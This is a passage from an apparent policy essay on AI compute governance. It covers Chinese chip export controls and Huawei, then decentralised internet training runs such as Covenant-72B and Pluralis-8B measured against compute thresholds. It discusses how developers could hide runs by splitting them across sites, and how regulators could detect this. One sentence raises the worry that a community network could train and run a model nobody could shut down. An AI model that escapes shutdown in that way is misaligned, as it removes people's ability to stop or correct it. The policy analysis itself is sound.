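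Chinese developers evidently expect the rule to hurt them. Moonshot, which makes Kimi K3, thinks it could take a year or more between major releases, up from six months, if it loses all its overseas computing power, according to The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026). Z.ai had planned to release GLM-5.5 in November but may now delay it until 2027. One person familiar with the matter blamed that delay partly on American companies' improved defences against distillation.

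These reports rely on unnamed people, and Moonshot's is a worst-case forecast. A company that has missed a deadline also has a reason to blame Washington. Still, these are the developers the rule targets, and they are planning for delays. In the same week, Z.ai released GLM-5.4, which it says matches models three or four times its size. If that is right, greater efficiency will offset part of the loss.

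### Whether the controls helped Huawei

Critics also argue that the controls have strengthened the industry they were supposed to hold back, which in Hirschman's terms is a perversity argument. Before 2022, Chinese developers had little reason to struggle with Huawei's software when they could buy Nvidia's chips. Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* says the ban destroyed their trust in that supply and made a "non-NVIDIA first" approach rational. By the first half of 2026, Nvidia's share of China's market for data-centre AI chips had fallen to 34 percent, while Huawei's had reached 28 percent (TechNode, *Nvidia’s China AI-chip share falls to 34% as Huawei reaches 28%*, 2026).

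More customers should also make Huawei's Ascend chips better. Developers report faults, Huawei fixes the software, and the next developers have an easier time. Nvidia built much of its advantage this way. Epoch AI takes the possibility seriously but thinks the process has barely begun in China.

Market share is an incomplete measure, however, because a company's share can grow even when the market has too few chips. Beijing also contributed to the shift by restricting imports of the H20, a weaker chip that Nvidia had designed for China, after Washington lifted its own 2025 restriction on it. China was also spending heavily on its chip industry well before 2022. Li (2026), in *China's AI chip share tops 50%, but Nvidia still rules frontier training*, found Nvidia still ahead in the most demanding work.

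The case that the controls hold China back rests mainly on manufacturing. Without the best chipmaking machines, SMIC fits about half as many transistors into a given area as TSMC. *China’s AI Chip Deficit*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, calculates that the best American AI chips were about five times as powerful as Huawei's and will be seventeen times as powerful by 2027. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, expect Huawei to stay around four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

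Both arguments can be right, because they concern different rules. The ban on selling chips gives Huawei customers it would not otherwise have, while the limits on chipmaking machines and memory stop it from making enough chips for them. A government that kept the ban but let the limits lapse would help Huawei considerably. For now, the shortage of memory and good machines seems to matter more than the extra customers.

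That could change after 2030. Epoch AI calculates that Huawei could make 12 to 18 million H100-equivalents in 2030, on optimistic assumptions about Chinese memory production. This would still be less than a fifth of what Nvidia may make in 2028, but it would be 14 to 20 times Huawei's output in 2026.

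## AI training over the internet and compute limits

Chip export rules and compute thresholds are easier to enforce if training a leading AI model takes a large data centre. Several groups have tried to show that one is unnecessary by training language models on machines in different places that exchange data over the internet. The largest of these runs used about a twentieth of the 10^25 FLOP at which the EU's extra duties begin, so none of them breached a control. But if such runs could produce models that match the leading ones, regulators might have to find thousands of ordinary buildings, where they now have to watch only a few enormous ones.

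### Why regulators look for data centres

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) gives three reasons why computation is easier to regulate than data or algorithms: outsiders can detect the equipment and electricity that training needs, governments can keep advanced chips from particular buyers, and lawmakers can measure computation in FLOP. Detection depends most on size. The largest runs draw well over 100 megawatts, about as much as 80,000 homes, according to *Distributed and Decentralised Training* (Kryś, Sharma and Egan, 2025). A developer cannot hide a site like that from satellites and grid operators, according to *Does Distributed Training Undermine Compute Governance?* (Rahman, 2026), a study from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that works on the risks of advanced AI.

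Governments still rely on developers to report their own figures. Ansari found that the EU, the United States and Britain had no independent technical way to check them. Cloud companies' billing records would help. Software can also recognise AI training from a cluster's power use and network traffic. It was 95 percent accurate in one set of tests, but nobody has systematically tested it against customers who try to disguise their work.

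Developers put their chips in one place for a technical reason. A model learns from one batch of data at a time, and after each batch the chips have to combine their changes to the weights. Inside a data centre this is very quick. Epoch AI's *How far can decentralized training over the internet scale?* (2025) works out how long it would take to train a model the size of DeepSeek's V3 over typical home connections. Each exchange would last about eight days, and the run would need 235,000 of them:

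235,000 × 8 days ≈ 1.9 million days ≈ 5,000 years

### Synchronising less often

The solution is for the groups of chips to exchange data less often. Each group trains its own copy of the model on its own share of the data for many steps. The groups then average their changes to the model and continue training from the result. If they do this every 500 steps instead of after every step, they send one five-hundredth as much data. They can also compress what they send.

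This costs some quality, because the copies drift apart between exchanges. Two changes that each improve the model separately may partly cancel out when the groups average them. In the experiments that Epoch AI reviewed, waiting up to 500 steps did little harm, but adding more groups did more. Going from one group to eight was like losing a third of the computation, so the same result took 1.5 times as much. If each further eightfold increase costs the same again, 10,000 groups would need

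1.5^(log₈ 10,000) ≈ 1.5^4.43 ≈ 6

times as much computation as a single data centre. This is a rough extrapolation, since nobody has trained a model with anything like 10,000 groups.

### The public runs

The rule of thumb from earlier sections puts the main runs on one scale. For Covenant-72B it gives

6 × (72 × 10^9) × (1.1 × 10^12) ≈ 4.8 × 10^23 FLOP

| Run | Parameters | Training tokens | Computation (FLOP) | Who could take part |
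|---|---|---|---|---|
| INTELLECT-1, 2024 | 10 billion | 1 trillion | 6 × 10^22 | Approved participants |
| Consilience 40B, 2025 | 40 billion | 1.2 trillion | 2.9 × 10^23 | Approved participants |
| Covenant-72B, March 2026 | 72 billion | 1.1 trillion | 4.8 × 10^23 | Anyone with eight top-end chips |
| Orion-100B, mid-2026 | 100 billion | 1.1 billion | 6.6 × 10^20 | Its makers, on rented chips |
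| Pluralis-8B, July 2026 | 8.6 billion | 500 billion | 2.6 × 10^22 | Anyone, mostly with consumer hardware |

The startup Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-1 on up to 112 H100 chips in 14 groups. Kryś and colleagues thought early runs like this were mainly meant to prove that worldwide training was feasible, not to produce the best possible model. INTELLECT-1 scored 33 percent on MMLU, a standard exam with four choices per question. Consilience 40B, from Nous Research, scored 24 percent, no better than guessing. Lidin, Sarfi and colleagues (2026), who built a competing model, report both scores in *Covenant-72B*. They tested a version of Consilience from its first run, while the project was still going.

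Covenant-72B was the first of these models to do well, scoring 67 percent on the same exam. That was slightly above LLaMA-2-70B, which Meta had trained in a conventional data centre on nearly twice as many tokens. Participants earned rewards through a blockchain, a shared public ledger, and could join without anyone's approval. At least 70 joined, with about 17 contributing at any one time. Their chips computed for 20 minutes, then exchanged results for 70 seconds, so they spent 94.5 percent of the time computing. Lidin and colleagues concluded that open participation is feasible "at unprecedented scale" for a run of this kind.

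That is true, but LLaMA-2 dates from 2023, and developers had since learned a lot about choosing training data. Lidin and colleagues acknowledge that their comparisons were not fully controlled. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, wrote in *ImportAI 449* (2026) that the run had used perhaps 160 chips, while the leading models take tens to hundreds of thousands. Taking part was also expensive, because each participant needed at least eight of Nvidia's B200 chips, which cost about $50 an hour to rent, according to Cruz in *Orion-100B*.

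Cruz's company, Macrocosmos, divided its model, Orion-100B, among the participants, so that each needed only one older chip. Cruz says that, to the company's knowledge, this was the largest run of its kind over the open internet. It was the largest by number of parameters, but the company stopped it after about two days to save money. By then it had used roughly one seven-hundredth of the computation used to train Covenant-72B. The run is evidence that the system works at that size, at about 65 percent of the speed of chips housed together, but it did not produce a useful model. In addition, all 48 chips were in five American data centres.

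Pluralis-8B came closest to the popular idea of volunteers pooling their home computers. Avraham, Shevchenko and colleagues (2026), in *Agora*, describe how 330 machines, most of them with consumer graphics chips, trained it over 40 days while participants joined and left more than 600 times. The run was 63 percent as efficient as training on H100s in a data centre, and the model was almost as good as one the team trained conventionally for comparison. Most public demonstrations have no such comparison, so this is the best measurement available of how much is lost by spreading out a run. The team says its system opens "a path to open-source frontier training". But the run used less than half the computation of INTELLECT-1, and the losses could be larger with many more machines.

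A project called Teutonic avoided the problem of synchronising by running a competition. From June to August 2026, participants took the current best model, trained it further on their own equipment, and submitted the result. If a submission was measurably better, it became the new starting point. This happened 203 times. Dendrite Holdings' *Teutonic-I 10B* gives the winning model's MMLU score as 75 percent, well above Covenant-72B's. Nobody has independently reproduced the score, and the developers have not documented whether test questions got into the training data.

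TAO Daily, a news site for enthusiasts, quoted Teutonic's founder as saying "We are going to train 1 Trillion", meaning a trillion parameters, but the winning model has 8.6 billion. The competition would still be hard to assess against a compute threshold. Participants chose their own equipment and methods, so the total computation is unknown, and a regulator would have to decide whether 203 successive winners count as one developer.

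### How long catching up would take

Epoch AI calculated in December 2025 that the largest internet runs had used about 1,000 times less computation than the largest conventional ones, such as xAI's Grok 4. They were growing about twentyfold a year, and conventional runs about fivefold. The gap was therefore closing by a factor of 20 ÷ 5 = 4 each year, and at that rate a 1,000-fold gap takes

ln 1,000 ÷ ln 4 ≈ 5 years

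to close. Epoch AI's own answer was five and a half years. Rounding probably explains the difference, since five and a half years corresponds to an initial gap of about 2,000.

Small changes in the growth rate greatly affect how long the gap takes to close. If internet runs grew only tenfold a year, the gap would halve each year and close in ten years. If they grew fivefold a year, it would never close.

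Epoch AI thought that developers could combine known methods to train much larger models over the internet. But it did not expect the fast growth to last, mainly because it thought volunteer networks would struggle to gather enough chips. The largest active network it found had about one three-hundredth of the useful speed of a leading data centre. The world had AI chips equivalent to 15.7 million H100s, but a network can use only those whose owners choose to join.

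To estimate how many people might join a training run over the internet, Epoch AI looked at two earlier projects. Folding@home, which simulates proteins on volunteers' computers, peaked at 2.43 × 10^18 operations a second. At that speed, 100 days would give about 2 × 10^25 FLOP, similar to the amount used to train GPT-4 and other leading models of its generation. The optimistic case is Bitcoin, where people have spent around $30 billion on mining machines, enough to pay for an AI data centre that could train a leading model of 2025.

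From these cases, Epoch AI concluded that internet runs could grow 50 to 5,000 times larger, and that fast growth could therefore continue for three to six years. That seems too long, because runs growing twentyfold a year would be 50 times larger in 1.3 years and 5,000 times larger in 2.8. Epoch AI apparently used the fourfold yearly rate at which the gap with the leading runs closes. Internet runs would still be about 160 times smaller than the leading ones after 1.3 years and 20 times smaller after 2.8. The corrected figures therefore strengthen Epoch AI's conclusion that internet training will not catch up this decade.

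The runs of 2026 also support that conclusion. Covenant-72B was already under way when Epoch AI published its analysis, and it used only about 1.7 times as much computation as Consilience 40B. No larger internet run seems to have finished since. On the earlier trend, one of about 6 × 10^24 FLOP should have appeared by now. If conventional runs kept growing fivefold, the gap widened during the year to roughly

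1,000 × 5 ÷ 1.7 ≈ 3,000

One year is a short record, and a single large run could restore the trend. The quality of the models did improve in 2026, and a wider range of people could take part.

Some advocates of open AI development have gone back to conventional hardware. Prime Intellect trained INTELLECT-3 on a centralised system. In September, *Marin's 535 billion parameter model training run launched* (Open Athena, 2026) announced a run that anyone can follow live, using computing power donated by a foundation named after Nvidia's chief executive and his wife. The model uses 23 billion parameters for each token and was due to finish training on 18 trillion tokens on 1 December. The planned total, all from one donor, was about 2.5 × 10^24 FLOP, about five times the computation used to train Covenant-72B.

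### One company with many sites, or many volunteers

Writers on AI policy often use "distributed" and "decentralised" training to mean the same thing. Kryś and colleagues propose using "distributed" when one organisation links several of its own sites, and "decentralised" when a community pools its machines with nobody in charge. The methods overlap, but they create different problems for regulators.

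Large companies link sites mainly because they cannot get enough electricity in one place. OpenAI trained GPT-4.5 across several data centres, and Google did the same with Gemini 1.5. Epoch AI's *Could decentralized training solve AI's power problem?* considers a single ten-gigawatt training run, which Rahman describes as spanning 23 large data centres joined by 4,800 kilometres of fibre-optic cable. Projects of this size are not hard to detect. The compute governance researchers Lennart Heim and Konstantin Pilz argue in Transformer's *Decentralized training isn't a policy nightmare* that only about a dozen companies own enough data centres to train a leading model, however they divide the work. Governments can monitor those companies' chip purchases instead of their buildings.

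A community training run has no owner whom a government can order to stop. Kryś and colleagues worry that a community network could eventually train and run a model that nobody could shut down, though they note that no project had yet become fully decentralised. The 2026 runs were not fully decentralised either. Covenant-72B's participants exchanged their results through storage accounts at Cloudflare, an American company, and a single program decided which machines could join the Pluralis run.

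Covenant-72B's makers left their blockchain network, Bittensor, within weeks of publishing their results. According to The Block's *'It is decentralization theatre'* (2026), their founder, Sam Dare, accused Bittensor's co-founder Jacob Steeves of secretly keeping control of the network and called its shared governance "decentralization theatre". Steeves did not directly address the accusation. If Dare is right, a government that wanted to stop a training run on the network would have known to contact Steeves.

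Community runs are also easy to notice, because they have to recruit. Templar Research published a progress report on Covenant-72B, *Checkpoint One*, during training, and the blockchain recorded who was taking part. Diffie had said of the volunteers who cracked DES that a large public effort is impossible to hide.

The harder problem for a compute threshold is a single well-funded developer who secretly divides a run among many places. Kryś and colleagues call this "compute structuring", by analogy with splitting bank deposits to avoid a reporting rule. The threshold still applies to the run's total compute, so splitting it only makes a violation harder to detect. A company that sells its model under its own name would gain little from this and could lose a great deal if a former employee talked. The public runs are weak evidence about secret ones, since none of their organisers had to buy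 chips quietly or keep anyone from talking.

### The sceptics

Dean Ball, who writes the AI policy newsletter Hyperdimensional, argued against compute thresholds in late 2024, in *Decentralized Training and the Fall of Compute Thresholds*. He wrote that cheaper computation and better methods soon make any fixed threshold out of date. He also objected that developers could avoid thresholds by training across many sites. American proposals at the time would have required data centres to check the identity of customers who used enough computation to train a large model. Ball argued that anyone who wanted to avoid the checks could work out from such a rule how much computation they could use at each site.

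He thought it unlikely that training would ever resemble Folding@home, and he did not expect leading American companies to hide their runs. He also didn't know whether a run could combine different kinds of chip, which Pluralis has since done on a small scale. He was still confident of progress because large companies, startups, universities and Chinese developers would all benefit from better methods, and the methods have improved.

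Ball accepted that a threshold can reasonably pick out the next models from the four largest companies. He objected to relying on one for long, or using one for rules that impose real costs. He also warned that trying to control AI development could drive it underground, as the war on drugs did with the drug trade. In Hirschman's terms this is a perversity argument, and a successful training run over the internet is no evidence for it. Evidence would have to show that developers had moved their training in response to a rule.

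The internet governance scholar Milton Mueller is sceptical for broader reasons. In *Rethinking AI Governance*, he argues that what people call AI is a set of applications of ordinary networked computing, and that no clear line separates governing it from governing everything else computers do. He concludes that proposals to govern AI often either cannot work or would require an extraordinary centralisation of power that could backfire on the people proposing them. A later paper, whose abstract The Living Library reproduces, traces AI to the beginnings of digital computing in the 1950s and describes the whole system as "globally ubiquitous".

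Mueller's argument is convincing for chatbots, spam filters and the thousands of other programs that use machine learning. It is less convincing for the largest training runs, because the chips they need come from a few manufacturers and few organisations can afford them. The second half of his argument, about power, applies more directly to compute limits. A government could probably enforce a strict limit by inspecting every cluster of chips in the country, but many people would reasonably object to that.

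### Low limits and high ones

How much internet training matters depends on the compute limit. The table compares Covenant-72B with three limits that Rahman discusses. The last two columns show how long internet runs would take to reach each limit if they grew from Covenant-72B's size at the rates Epoch AI measured for internet and conventional runs.

| Limit (FLOP) | Where it comes from | Covenant-72B's share of it | Time at 20-fold growth a year | Time at 5-fold growth a year |
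|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | Proposed international ban on larger runs | About half | 3 months | 6 months |
| 10^25 | EU AI Act | 1/21 | 1 year | 1.9 years |
| 10^26 | California's SB 53 | 1/210 | 1.8 years | 3.3 years |

Rahman concludes that a well-funded developer could exceed existing and proposed compute limits by spreading a training run over sites too small to attract a regulator's attention, but that the difficulty rises steeply with the limit. This conclusion rests on a simulation that extrapolates from published results to runs far larger than anyone has tried over the internet. Rahman considers the simulation's assumptions mostly pessimistic about how well such training would work, so exceeding the limits could be easier in practice than in the simulation.

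The proposed countermeasures target things that a developer cannot reduce by spreading machines across sites. Rahman recommends tracking chips, because a training run spread across a thousand sites needs at least as many chips as a run at one site. Forensic accountants could look for the money that paid for the chips. Rahman would also require owners to register any cluster that exceeds a limit on either speed or memory, since chips need enough memory to hold the model.

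Whistleblowers may be the cheapest protection. If 100 people know about a secret run and each independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it, there is a 63 percent chance that at least one does. LLaMA's weights were so likely to leak for the same reason. A high compute limit makes a report more likely, because breaking it takes a larger project, which needs more people.

Each measure has weaknesses. The large number of chips smuggled into China suggests that ownership records would be incomplete. Kryś and colleagues point out that a cloud company sees only its own customers, so companies would have to share information to detect a divided run. The researchers thought work on this was moving too slowly. Meters built into the chips could count operations directly, but Ansari cites estimates that they would take 18 months to four years to develop and another four years to become common.

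Compute limits are harder to apply to the later stages of training. In reinforcement learning, a model attempts many tasks and learns from its scores. Different machines can generate the attempts separately, so they need to exchange much less data. Prime Intellect used more than 800 machines this way to train INTELLECT-2, starting from a finished model with 32 billion parameters. Later tests found that INTELLECT-2 seemed to do worse than the model it started from, though Kryś and colleagues could not say whether spreading out the work was to blame. A rule that counts only the first stage of training would not cover such a project. The proposed international ban has a lower limit for further training, 10^23 FLOP, which is even easier to exceed unnoticed.

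A limit near the amount of compute used to train the leading models is the easiest to enforce, because few organisations can reach it and a hidden run would have to be enormous. But as methods improve, models below that limit will become capable enough to worry about, and a government that lowers the limit to cover them will have many more people to watch. A ban at 10^24 FLOP would already apply to Marin, whose developers let anyone follow their training run live.
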